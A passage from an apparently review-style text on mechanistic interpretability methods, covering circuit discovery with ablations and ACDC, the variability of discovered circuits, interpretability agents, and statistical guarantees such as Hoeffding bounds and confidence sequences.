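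Sun and Toneva test whether two networks share an explanation, without having to choose an explanation for either. They make many variants of each network by altering the parts that don't affect the behaviour, so the variants should have the same explanation as the original. They then check whether a network's internal representations resemble those of its own variants more than those of the other network. If so, the two networks' explanations probably differ. The score is near 1 when the networks are indistinguishable and near 0 when they are easy to tell apart.

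To check the method, Sun and Toneva wrote six programs that decide whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, and built 100 transformers for each program. Four programs sorted the list and two counted. Scores were high between transformers with the same program, averaged 0.43 among the four sorting programs, and averaged 0.01 between sorting and counting programs. On the name task, models scored 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two, which agrees with earlier work that found different circuits in the two families. Sun and Toneva suggest interpreting a small model in place of a large one where the two match. The method can't supply that interpretation, though, and on the name task it relied on circuits that other researchers had already found.

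### Matching the claim to the evidence

The wording of interpretability papers often hides these differences. Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 papers with what the methods behind them could establish. They used Pearl's three levels of causal question: whether two things go together, whether changing one changes the other, and what would have happened in a particular case if one thing had been different. About half of the claims could be read as stronger than the evidence. That figure depends on how they classified verbs such as "encodes", which some authors use loosely, and they don't take it to mean that the findings are unreliable.

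Joshi and colleagues point out that calling patched components "the mechanism" implies that the network needs them and that nothing else could do their job. Testing whether the network needs them requires removing them under a stated rule about whether backup components may respond. Showing that nothing else could do their job requires a defined set of alternatives to rule out, because nobody can exclude every conceivable one.

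Hu and colleagues add requirements for claims about a component's role, how several roles fit together, and what stays the same in other settings. The table applies both papers' advice to the addition example.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The activation contains information about $x + y$ | A probe that predicts $x + y$ on new inputs |
| The component affects the answer | A larger change when researchers overwrite it than when they overwrite comparable components |
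| The component plays the role of $x + y$ | The predicted answers after swaps, on new pairs that separate $x + y$ from its rivals |
| The network follows the whole algorithm | Correct predictions when researchers swap each variable alone and several together, and little loss when they resample the rest |
| This is the only explanation | A stated set of alternatives and a test that each of them fails |
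| The explanation holds elsewhere | The same tests on other kinds of input, or in other models |

We can know what every component does without knowing how the components depend on one another. Hu and colleagues illustrate this with a motor region in the mouse brain, where neurons on both sides hold a signal about the coming movement during a short delay. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity soon returned to the normal pattern. That side might have recovered by itself, or the other side might have restored it, and silencing one side at a time could not show which. When researchers silenced both sides, the activity did not recover before the delay ended, so the intact side had probably supplied the missing signal in the one-sided experiments.

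The last row of the table depends on how abstract the claim is. Hu and colleagues cite studies in which the algorithm for a task stayed fairly consistent across training and model size while the components that carried it out changed. A claim that a particular head copies names may therefore fail in the next model, or later in the same model's training, even if some head still copies names.

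## Choosing each intervention from earlier results

Testing a whole explanation takes many interventions. A researcher can choose all of them before the first run, or choose each one after seeing the results of the earlier ones. Choosing adaptively can find combinations of components in far fewer runs, but only if the network responds in certain ways. Two adaptive searches of the same network can also give different answers.

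### A backup pair among eight heads

Suppose eight attention heads might contribute to a behaviour, and heads 3 and 6 back each other up, so the behaviour fails only if both are ablated. Ablating the heads one at a time takes eight tests, none of which breaks the behaviour. A fixed plan that ablates every pair takes $8 \times 7 / 2 = 28$ tests, and only one of them breaks the behaviour.

In an adaptive search, the researcher ablates all eight heads and then restores them one by one. If restoring a head brings back the behaviour, the researcher ablates that head again before restoring the next.

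| Test | Head restored | Heads ablated during the test | Behaviour | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | All eight | Absent | Start restoring |
| 2 | 1 | 2–8 | Absent | Leave 1 restored |
| 3 | 2 | 3–8 | Absent | Leave 2 restored |
| 4 | 3 | 4–8 | Present | Ablate 3 again |
| 5 | 4 | 3, 5–8 | Absent | Leave 4 restored |
| 6 | 5 | 3, 6–8 | Absent | Leave 5 restored |
| 7 | 6 | 3, 7, 8 | Present | Ablate 6 again |
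| 8 | 7 | 3, 6, 8 | Absent | Leave 7 restored |
| 9 | 8 | 3, 6 | Absent | Stop |

After nine tests, only the backup pair is still ablated. The adaptive search saves more tests in larger networks. For the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, testing every pair would take 10,296 tests, while the adaptive search takes 145. Restoring heads in blocks and halving the block each time would find a single backup pair in at most 19 tests.

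The comparison with 28 tests is a little unfair, though, because a fixed plan can find the pair in eight. Chen and colleagues prove that denoising recovers every input to an OR gate, and a backup pair is an OR gate. A researcher could therefore decide in advance to restore each head alone while the other seven stay ablated, and only heads 3 and 6 would bring back the behaviour.

The adaptive search has a clearer advantage when the behaviour has two requirements. Suppose it needs either head 3 or head 6, and also either head 2 or head 7. Ablating any one head leaves the behaviour intact because each has a backup, and restoring any one head doesn't bring the behaviour back because the other requirement is still unmet. The 16 tests in those two fixed plans therefore identify none of the four heads. The adaptive search still finds heads 3 and 6 in nine tests, because it has already restored head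 2 before it reaches head 3. A second search that leaves heads 3 and 6 intact finds the other pair in seven more tests.

### When ablating more restores the behaviour

The search relies on the assumption that ablating more heads never brings the behaviour back. If so, leaving more heads intact never removes it. In test 4, restoring head 3 revived the behaviour when the only other intact heads were 1 and 2. By the end, heads 1, 2, 4, 5, 7 and 8 were all intact, so under this assumption restoring head 3 would still revive the behaviour, and head 3 belongs in the final set.

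Now suppose that head 8 pushes the network towards the wrong answer. Heads 3 and 6 normally outweigh it, and if all three are ablated, the rest of the network gets the answer right by a small margin. The behaviour fails if only heads 3 and 6 are ablated. But the first test ablates all eight heads, so the behaviour survives, and the researcher concludes that none of them is needed. The fixed list of 28 pairs would still find heads 3 and 6, because one of its tests ablates only those two.

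Real networks can break the assumption too. The 118 heads outside the name circuit help while the circuit is intact but do harm once it is removed. Real scores also vary by degree, so the researcher has to choose a cut-off. And a search that starts with everything ablated begins in a state the network never reaches by itself.

Searches that start from the intact network have a similar problem. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a greedy method that removes components one at a time for as long as the remaining circuit stays faithful. A stricter version goes through the remaining components repeatedly, until removing any one of them would make the circuit unfaithful. Even then, removing two together might leave it faithful. For example, one head might write a misleading signal that a second head cancels. Removing only one head leaves the other's signal uncancelled and makes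 the circuit unfaithful, but removing both does not. The greedy search would keep both heads, and a reader might conclude that the behaviour needs them.

### What causal graph discovery proves

Causal graph discovery has exact results on how much choosing each intervention from earlier results reduces the number of interventions needed. In the standard problem, researchers know from passive observation which of $n$ variables are directly linked, but not always which causes which. When they set a variable to a new value, its effects change but its causes don't, which reveals the direction of every link it has.

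Adaptivity helps most when the links form a tree, with no loops. If passive observation has ruled out any variable with two separate causes, all the arrows must point away from a single root, so a tree with $n$ variables has only $n$ possible graphs, one for each choice of root (Zhou, Elahi and Kocaoglu, 2024, *Sample Efficient Bayesian Learning of Causal Graphs from Interventions*).

If 1,000 variables form a line, intervening on the middle one shows whether the root is to its left, to its right, or at the middle. Repeating this on the half that contains the root finds it in at most nine interventions. A plan fixed in advance needs 500 interventions, because it has to work wherever the root is and so must include at least one end of every link. If it left out both ends of a link, it couldn't determine that link's direction when the root was at one of them.

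In the worst case, fixed plans for trees need a number of interventions proportional to $n$, while adaptive plans need about $\log n$. Some trees are easy for both kinds of plan. For example, if every variable links to one hub, a single intervention on the hub reveals the direction of every link.

A plan can also be partly adaptive. Choo and Shiragur (2023), in *Adaptivity Complexity for Causal Graph Discovery*, studied plans with $r$ rounds, where the researchers fix all the interventions within a round before it starts. For $r$ up to $\log n$, the number of interventions needed is on the order of

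$$r \, n^{1/r} \, \nu,$$

where $\nu$ is the number that someone would need just to verify the right graph. They also prove that no plan can do better than this in the worst case, apart from a constant factor. In the line of 1,000 variables, two rounds already remove most of the cost. The researcher intervenes on 22 evenly spaced variables, finds which gap of at most 43 variables contains the root, and then intervenes on every second variable in that gap. The total is 43 interventions, compared with 500 in one round. This is useful for anyone with many processors, since all the runs in a round can happen at the same time.

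Adaptivity doesn't always help. *Learning Causal Graphs with Small Interventions* (Shanmugam, Kocaoglu and colleagues, 2015) considers graphs in which every variable is linked to every other. For these graphs, a deterministic adaptive plan needs, in the worst case, enough interventions that for every pair of variables, at least one intervention includes one and not the other. A fixed plan has to meet the same requirement. Adaptive plans that choose at random can do better.

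In other problems, researchers know the whole graph and want to learn how each variable responds to its causes. In *Learning and Testing Causal Models with Interventions*, Acharya, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2018) give the example of an engineer who has built a circuit from a known design and wants an accurate model of how it actually behaves. They show that about $\log n$ interventions fixed in advance are enough for a graph with $n$ variables, and that some graphs require about $\log n$ even if each intervention is chosen using earlier results. This small number is enough because one intervention can set many variables at once, and each variable has only a few direct causes whose values have to be covered.

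A neural network resembles the engineer's circuit more than the tree, because its architecture already gives every connection and its direction. We don't need experiments to find out whether head 3.0 influences head 9.9 or the reverse. If the analogy holds, choosing interventions adaptively should not help much.

The analogy fails when a component has many direct causes. In GPT-2 small, a head in the last layer reads a stream to which 132 earlier heads and 11 MLP layers have written. Acharya and colleagues' lower bound grows exponentially with the number of direct causes, so their $\log n$ result is of almost no use for a component with 143 of them. The aims also differ. The engineer wants a model of the real circuit, but interpretability researchers already have a perfect model in the weights. They want to know which few components a behaviour depends on, which is more like searching for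 the root of the tree. Neither theorem gives the number of ablations needed to find a circuit. The tree result does show that fewer experiments are needed when the structure lets each answer rule out many possibilities. In the eight-head example, the assumption that more ablation never helps provides that structure.

### How ACDC prunes connections

ACDC, the automated circuit search from 2023, is a practical example of an adaptive plan. It has five steps.

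1. The researcher runs the corrupted prompts and saves the activations.
2. The search starts with every connection in place and visits the components in order, from the output back to the input.
3. At each component, it takes one incoming connection and replaces the value that travels along it with the corrupted value.
4. If the output barely changes, the replacement is permanent. Otherwise, the search restores the connection.
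5. After the last component, the connections that remain are the circuit.

Let $G$ be the full network, $H$ the network with the replacements made so far, and $D$ the average KL divergence between two networks' outputs. ACDC removes a connection $e$ if

$$D(G \,\|\, H \setminus e) - D(G \,\|\, H) < \tau,$$

where $\tau$ is a threshold that the researcher chooses.

Because the test depends on $H$, the order of the search matters. If heads 3 and 6 back each other up, ACDC removes the first one it tests without harm and then has to keep the other. The resulting circuit is faithful whichever head remains, but it doesn't show that there was a backup. The search that starts with all eight heads ablated finds both, because it looks for a set whose removal breaks the behaviour, while ACDC looks for a set that is enough to preserve it. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*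 confirms this on a toy network with an OR gate. The order also mattered in a small trained model on the induction task, where ACDC gave better circuits when it tested each layer's heads in increasing numerical order instead of the usual decreasing order, although the numbering is arbitrary.

The threshold has a larger effect. The network behind the docstring circuit has 1,377 connections, and the same study ran ACDC on it at two thresholds:

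| Network | Connections | KL divergence from the full network | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | 1,377 | 0 | 0.48 |
| ACDC, $\tau = 0.005$ | 258 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| ACDC, $\tau = 0.095$ | 34 | 1.2 | −1.7 |
| Circuit found by hand | 37 | 1.1 | −1.6 |

Both of these small circuits prefer a wrong answer on average, even though the 34-connection circuit closely matches the one researchers had found by hand. The threshold limits the damage from each removal but not the total damage, which can build up over more than a thousand removals.

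On the name task, a threshold of 0.0575 gave a circuit with nine heads, all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had identified. The circuit left out the negative name movers. Lowering the threshold to about 0.004 added them, but also added several heads that Wang and colleagues had not listed. When the search used the logit difference instead of KL divergence, no threshold recovered the negative name movers, presumably because removing them improves that score.

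On the Greater-Than task, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections in GPT-2 small. All 68 belong to the circuit that earlier researchers had found by hand, but that circuit has 262 connections, so ACDC left out about three quarters of it. Comparison with a published circuit is an imperfect test, because the published circuits probably contain errors too.

### Seventy-five circuits for one task

If the result depends on the order, the threshold and the prompts, two different circuits may not mean that the network works in two different ways. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this on a copying task, in which the model has to produce "D" after a sequence such as "A B C D … A B C". They drew the words from four bands, grouped by how often they appear in the training data, and added a fifth, control condition that mixed the bands in their natural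 proportions. They ran ACDC on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, using three fresh samples of words in each condition, which gave $5 \times 5 \times 3 = 75$ circuits.

They measured the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of connections in both by the number in at least one. To test whether the differences mattered, they started with the connections that all five conditions shared and added those that ACDC had found in only one condition. If these extra connections helped specifically with rare words, adding them should raise accuracy on rare words but not on common ones.

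| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Gain on other bands as a share of gain on own band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.80 | 0.76 | 81% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.59 | 0.56 | 93% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.45 | 0.43 | 96% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 94% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.39 | 0.37 | 97% |

In the largest model, two runs on the same kind of words shared only 39% of their connections, hardly more than two runs on different kinds. Yet the extra connections helped almost equally on every kind of word. Circuits from one sample reached 99–102% of their usual accuracy on another sample from the same band. In the four larger models, the connections found in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the gap between the shared core and the full circuit.

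Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the circuits carry out the same computation and that ACDC picks one of many workable sets of connections. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to follow two rules that used different components. The tests detected this separation in the six trained models where direct ablations confirmed it. A smaller study of subject-verb agreement gave the same pattern as the copying task.

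The circuits are not fully interchangeable, though. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on common words, but circuits from the two more common bands scored only 71.7% on rare words. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to size, since the rare-word circuits are larger and contain most of the connections in the others. The extra connections also gave a small but statistically significant advantage on the band they came from. This advantage disappeared when the researchers replaced activations with zeros, but zeros also ruined the larger models' performance, which would have made a difference hard to detect.

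They also swapped the residual stream at the last word between bands. In the four larger models, the output followed the swapped-in run at least 94% of the time. This is weaker evidence than the transfer of whole circuits, because in late layers the stream at that position already contains the answer, regardless of how the network computed it. None of these tests could detect a difference between word positions or between features inside one component.

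One practical remedy is to repeat the search on new samples and keep the connections that most runs select. This raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points. It also multiplies the computing time, and the study's circuit searches took about 736 hours in total on graphics processors.

Many studies use an evaluation shortcut that would have hidden the problem. They keep all the outgoing connections of every component in the circuit, not just the ones the search selected. In Pythia-1.4B, scoring the shared core this way raised its accuracy by 85 percentage points. Different circuits will seem equally good if the test restores most of the connections the search removed.

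### Adaptive search and fixed rankings

Instead of pruning, one can score every component or connection once in the intact network and keep the highest-scoring ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared ACDC with such a ranking, based on attribution patching with averaged gradients. With the same number of connections, ACDC's circuits reached 88–96% accuracy in the four larger models, while the ranking's circuits reached 2–15%. The ranking needed two to five times as many connections to reach half of the full model's accuracy. A ranking can select connections that don't join up into a working path.

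ACDC also measures each effect exactly, while the gradients only estimate it, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adaptivity. The same kind of gradient-based ranking did well on the *MIB* benchmark, which averages scores over many circuit sizes.

In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) compared an adaptive search with two rankings of attention heads in Pythia-410M. Their prompts contained 200 symbols, each a B or a C, and asked for one of two words, neither of which was correct. They looked for the heads through which the number of Bs affects the model's preference between the words. The adaptive search builds a set greedily, testing each candidate head together with those already chosen. One ranking orders heads by their direct contribution to the logit difference, and the other by the effect of patching each head alone.

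The score is the sum of two numbers and has a maximum of 2. The first number is the share of the effect that disappears when the researchers ablate the whole set. The second measures how well patching the set reproduces the effect.

| Order of the symbols | Heads in the set | Greedy search | Ranking by direct contribution | Ranking by patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bs first | 1 | 1.88 | 1.88 | 1.87 |
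| Cs first | 12 | 1.41 | 1.35 | 1.29 |
| Alternating | 3 | 1.83 | 1.77 | 1.70 |
| Random | About 7 | 1.69 | 1.61 | 1.52 |

The greedy search scored highest, by a small margin, whenever the set had more than one head. We should expect some advantage, since the search optimises the quantity that the table reports, and only the random order provides new prompts for the evaluation. But the random order also shows the largest gain. Compared with the ranking by direct contribution, the search improved the part of the score that depends on patching and did slightly worse on ablation. The methods used equal numbers of heads, but the greedy search needed more runs. A fixed ranking may therefore be good enough for finding the heads that matter most.

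### Agents that design their own experiments

ACDC adapts only narrowly because it chooses each test by a fixed rule. A human researcher can also invent new kinds of tests. In 2024, Tamar Rott Shaham and colleagues built MAIA, an AI agent that does this for vision models. It generates and edits images, observes how a neuron responds, and uses the result to revise its hypothesis and design the next test.

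*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct comparison so far between an agent of this kind and a fixed plan. It tests both on six language-model circuits that other researchers had already explained, including the name circuit and the Greater-Than circuit. Both systems used Claude Opus 4.1 (2025), received the list of components, and had to describe what each component does.

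The agent worked in rounds. In each round, it read the latest results, wrote three to five hypotheses, and chose the next experiments. It could patch activations, see where a head attends, and translate a component's output into the words it makes more likely. It could also write new prompts, for example to test whether a head that responds to giving also responds to talking. It averaged 14.2 tool calls over 4.5 rounds per component, and made 6,382 calls in all. The other system received a fixed batch of results from the same tools, on ten prompts from the task, and had to explain the component in a single attempt.

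A second model, GPT-5, then matched each explanation to one of the roles in the published account. The two systems scored about the same, and neither consistently reproduced the human accounts.

Haklay and colleagues also tried a measure that doesn't depend on the published explanations. Each system had sorted the components into groups with a shared function. If two heads have the same function, exchanging their weights should hardly change the model's output. The researchers used this to score the groupings from −1 to 1, where a higher score means that heads in the same group are more alike than heads in different groups. The table gives the average scores.

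| Task | Random groups | Published groups | Agent | Fixed batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Names, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms, GPT-2 small | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Colours of objects, GPT-2 medium | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Contents of boxes, LLaMA-7B | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The agent did better on two tasks and the fixed batch on three, but most of the differences were smaller than the variation between runs. So this measure doesn't show a benefit from choosing interventions adaptively either.

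Memory may have contributed to the similar scores. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the name circuit without giving it any results, it listed the groups of heads and their roles, and most of the heads it named were right. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled parts of the published account. If both models already have the answer in memory, the choice of experiments can have little effect on the scores. On a task about which object is in which box, Claude showed no sign of having memorised the published algorithm but could still guess one much like it.

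To measure how much the systems relied on memory, the researchers mixed the real results for the name task with scrambled ones. Both systems did much worse once the scrambled share exceeded about 70%, so they were using the evidence. Below that level, the scores hardly changed, either because the systems made up for the lost evidence from memory or because they could still detect the real pattern.

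The scoring could also miss the benefits of adaptivity. It compares only the final explanations, so an agent gets no credit for testing a hypothesis on new prompts and rejecting it. The published accounts divide each circuit into only two to seven roles, so a plausible guess is fairly likely to match. A careful agent can lose points for a correct conclusion that differs from the published account. Earlier researchers had described head 2.6 of Pythia-160M as a previous-token head, but the agent's experiments didn't consistently show that pattern. Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 ordinary texts, and the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of them.

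The systems also received the components in advance and studied them one at a time, so they never had to search for a backup pair, the kind of work where adaptivity should help most. The comparison is therefore good evidence that a fixed batch of interventions can be enough to recognise a familiar role, but weak evidence about finding unfamiliar mechanisms.

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, built a later agent, InterpAgent, which explains features that sparse autoencoders find in Google's Gemma-2 models. It starts with a one-shot description of a feature, based on the texts that activate it most. In each round, it writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature if the description is right and 12 similar prompts that should not, scores the description on seven measures, and revises the description where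 it scored worst.

After up to four revisions, a revised description ranked above the original for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini as the agent's model, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. However, with four revisions and one original, a revision would rank first 80% of the time even if all five descriptions were equally good. The same seven measures were also used to guide the revisions and to assess them, which favours the revisions. Adaptive experiments also need special care for their averages to be valid.

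The individual cases are more persuasive. The one-shot description of one feature was "knowledge and understanding expressions about technology and troubleshooting". After testing, the agent described it as informal French phrasing in technical discussions. The original texts were apparently both French and technical, and only new prompts could separate the two. A fixed plan could also have included French prompts, but only if its author already suspected that the language mattered.

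## Statistical validity of fixed and adaptive experiments

When an agent writes prompts to break its own hypothesis, its results usually overstate how often the hypothesis fails on ordinary prompts. A plan fixed in advance avoids this problem, and standard formulas then give the uncertainty in the average. Researchers who choose interventions as they go can also get valid averages, but they need other formulas and often more runs.

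### What a fixed plan guarantees

A network gives the same score every time for the same sentence and intervention. The uncertainty arises because researchers test only a sample of the sentences and interventions that their claim covers. If each score lies between 0 and 1, they can use Hoeffding's inequality, which Asiaee applies to the average score $\theta$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true average lies within

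$$\hat\theta_n \pm \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $\hat\theta_n$ is the average over $n$ tests. For 95% confidence ($\delta = 0.05$) and a half-width of $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the number of tests must satisfy

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2} = \frac{\ln 40}{2 \times 0.05^2} = \frac{3.689}{0.005} \approx 738.$$

Halving the width takes four times as many tests, or 2,952. The formula works for any distribution of scores in that range, but the draws must be independent and the researcher must fix $n$ before seeing any results. Logit differences have no fixed range, so a researcher has to clip them or use another formula.

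The interval also applies only to the population that the researcher sampled. If the sentences come from 15 templates, even a million of them do not guarantee that the result holds for a sixteenth template.

### Stopping when the result looks good

Suppose a researcher tests an attention head on 100 sentences, finds no significant effect, adds 100 more, tests again, and repeats this until the p-value falls below 0.05. A p-value is the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed if there were no effect. If there is no effect, a single test at the 0.05 level therefore gives a false alarm at most 5% of the time, but each extra test adds another chance of a false alarm.

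Repeatedly checking the data and stopping once the result is significant gave a false positive 37.6% of the time in a simulation with 100 checks (Patra and Jha, 2026, *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*). With no limit on the number of checks, the rate is 100% (Johari, Pekelis and Walsh, 2015, *Always Valid Inference*). Readers can rarely detect the problem from the published data because they would need to know the researcher's stopping rule (*Hypothesis testing with e-values*, 2024).

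### Reporting the best of many heads

Scanning many components causes a similar problem. If none of GPT-2 small's 144 heads affected a behaviour, testing each at the 0.05 level would produce about seven false positives on average. The largest estimate in a scan also tends to be too high, because random error helped make it the largest.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error among the $K$ tests, so that each uses $\delta/K$. With 144 heads, the number of sentences needed for a half-width of 0.05 rises to

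$$\frac{\ln(2 \times 144/0.05)}{0.005} \approx 1{,}732.$$

All 144 intervals then hold simultaneously with 95% confidence, so the researcher can pick the best head and still trust its interval. The number of sentences needed per component grows slowly with the number of components. Scanning all 32,491 connections in GPT-2 small would take about 2,816 sentences per connection.

A less strict option is to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the reported findings. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) applies the standard method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, to 18 combinations of model and intervention. After the correction, 14 remained significant.

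*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 demonstration in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. Some brain regions seemed to respond because the standard analysis they used didn't correct for the number of regions tested. The paper reproduces this mistake in a BERT model with random weights. Some directions in the model's activations correlated with whether a film review was positive, at $p < 0.05$. Correcting for multiple comparisons should remove these findings.

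The correction doesn't help with a probe that beats chance on the same random network, since even random weights can preserve information about the words. A better comparison is to apply the method to $B$ networks with random weights and calculate

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random networks that score at least as high}}{B + 1}.$$

With $B$ control networks or random sets of heads, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(B+1)$, which is 0.048 for $B = 20$. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026) used 20 random control sets in each of 12 settings, so no setting could have remained significant after correction for 12 comparisons. The smallest p-value would have had to be at most $0.05/12 \approx 0.0042$, which requires at least 239 control sets per setting.

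Researchers can also select heads on one set of prompts and measure their effects on another. Huang used 100 examples of the word-copying task to choose the five heads in GPT-2 small with the largest effects, then tested them on 100 new examples. Ablating one of these heads lowered the log-probability of the correct word by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.051 for random heads from the same layers. None of 1,000 random sets had as large an average effect as the chosen five, so $p = 1/1{,}001 \approx 0.001$.

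The evidence that these heads are specific to copying was much weaker. Their effect was larger on copying than on addition, but the difference was not significant at the 0.05 level ($p = 0.078$). Huang committed in advance to a single rerun with 500 examples, which gave $p = 0.274$. Someone who had kept adding examples until the p-value fell below 0.05 might have reported the opposite conclusion. Addition was also a poor comparison task, because the model got every sum wrong.

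### How much discovered circuits vary

A circuit search makes thousands of these selections at once, and researchers usually report the result without any measure of uncertainty. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, first measured the exact effect of every connection in GPT-2 small on individual prompts. The standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean. When they used attribution patching, which estimates the effects from gradients, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

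Averaging over many prompts makes that variation less serious. With 100 independent prompts, a standard deviation of half the mean gives a standard error of 5% of the mean, and a standard deviation equal to the mean gives 10%. A connection with a large effect will therefore be selected almost every time, but many connections near the cut-off may move in or out of the circuit.

To measure this, Méloux and colleagues repeated a gradient-based search on 100 resampled versions of the same dataset, on new datasets from the same generator, and on paraphrased prompts. The table shows the average overlap between pairs of circuits, using the same measure as Bayat Makou and colleagues.

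| Model and task | Same data, resampled | New data | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, names | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, names | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Greater-Than | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| GPT-2 small, verb agreement | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
| Llama-3.2-1B, verb agreement | 0.66 | 0.80 | – |

Across all the models and tasks, the averages for the three tests were 0.561, 0.790 and 0.799. The last average leaves out verb agreement, where circuits were unusually stable. For the five combinations of model and task that had all three tests, the averages were about 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80.

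Resampling the same data changed the circuits more than using new data did. Resampling draws examples with replacement, so some appear several times and about a third not at all, which makes each sample less informative. This may explain only part of the difference. On the name task in Llama-3.2-1B, the circuits' answers differed from the model's on 66% of resampled prompts and only 15% of new ones, so the two sets of data may have differed in other ways.

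Changing the method's settings had a larger effect. In the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.2-1B, Méloux and colleagues tried seven combinations of settings and compared each circuit with the most typical one. The overlap fell as low as 0.086 on Greater-Than and 0.071 on the name task, but these circuits were tiny. The 0.071 comes from circuits of 6 and 9 connections that shared one connection, and both disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts. This is good evidence that the search was unreliable, but not that the model has several good circuits for the task. The Greater-Than case is more troubling, because circuits of 10 and 28 connections shared only 3 but had almost the same error, about 20%.

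Méloux and colleagues suggest an average overlap of at least 0.8 across 100 resamples as a tentative minimum for calling a circuit stable. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that circuits with an overlap of 0.39 worked almost equally well on each other's data, which is a reason not to treat this minimum as a test of whether a circuit is correct.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, trace some of the instability to the scoring formula. A common version of integrated gradients moves the input from corrupted to clean in equal steps and multiplies an activation's total change by its average gradient. Suppose an activation rises by 3 in the first step, where its gradient is 1, and by 1 in the second, where its gradient is 5. The formula gives $4 \times 3 = 12$. Another formula, conductance, multiplies each gradient by the change in its own step,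 which gives the combined contribution of the two steps, $3 \times 1 + 1 \times 5 = 8$. Circuits found with conductance overlapped across samples at least as much as those found with the first formula, and often more.

Better scoring doesn't remove the differences between templates. In GPT-2 small, Wu and colleagues found two groups of templates for subject-verb agreement whose circuits shared almost no connections. In one case, a patch based on a circuit from another sentence was meant to encourage plural verbs but made the model favour singular ones. They conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, because people can phrase a task in countless ways.

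This result is compatible with the high overlap for paraphrases in the table because Méloux and colleagues compared circuits averaged over whole datasets, while Wu and colleagues compared circuits for single sentences, grouped by template. A circuit averaged over a similar mix of templates can be stable even if no single template uses it.

### Intervals that allow continual checking

Researchers who want to check results as they arrive can replace the confidence interval with a confidence sequence. This is a series of intervals $C_1, C_2, \ldots$, one after each test, such that

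$$P(\theta \in C_n \text{ for every } n) \ge 1 - \delta.$$

An ordinary confidence interval has its stated probability of containing the true value only at one sample size, chosen in advance. In a confidence sequence, that probability applies to all the intervals simultaneously. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) explains that the guarantee therefore still holds when researchers check the results continually or stop early.

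Asiaee's Certified Interventional Fidelity applies confidence sequences to interventions on neural networks. The simpler of its two methods uses Hoeffding's inequality after every test, but divides the permitted error among the tests:

$$\delta_n = \frac{6\delta}{\pi^2 n^2}, \qquad C_n = \hat\theta_n \pm \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta_n)}{2n}}.$$

The shares $\delta_n$ add up to $\delta$, however long the experiment runs. Reaching a half-width of 0.05 now takes 4,172 tests instead of 738. Better constructions need fewer tests. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018) describes one that is less than twice as wide as an ordinary interval over a very large range of sample sizes.

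The tighter of Asiaee's methods imagines a gambler who bets against each possible value $m$ of the average. The gambler starts with 1 unit of money, and after $n$ tests has

$$K_n(m) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} \big(1 + \lambda_t (Y_t - m)\big),$$

where $Y_t$ is the score on test $t$ and $\lambda_t$ is the size of the bet, which depends only on earlier results. If the true average is $m$, the game is fair, and the chance that the gambler ever reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20. The method therefore rules out every $m$ against which the gambler has reached 20 units, and the remaining values form a 95% confidence sequence.

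The betting method works well when the scores hardly vary. Suppose every score is 1 and the gambler bets against an average of 0.9 with $\lambda = 0.5$, the largest bet Asiaee allows. Each test multiplies the money by $1 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 1.05$, so it passes 20 after 62 tests. When Asiaee compared a network with an identical copy of itself, the betting method took 64 tests to establish at least 90% agreement, and the simpler method took 889. The betting method took two more tests than in the example because its bets start at zero.

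To check the guarantee, Asiaee simulated a researcher who looked at the results after every 10 tests and stopped as soon as the interval excluded a chosen value. Over 500 runs, the 95% betting intervals contained the true average 96.6% of the time, and the simpler intervals always contained it.

### Certifying circuits and compressed networks

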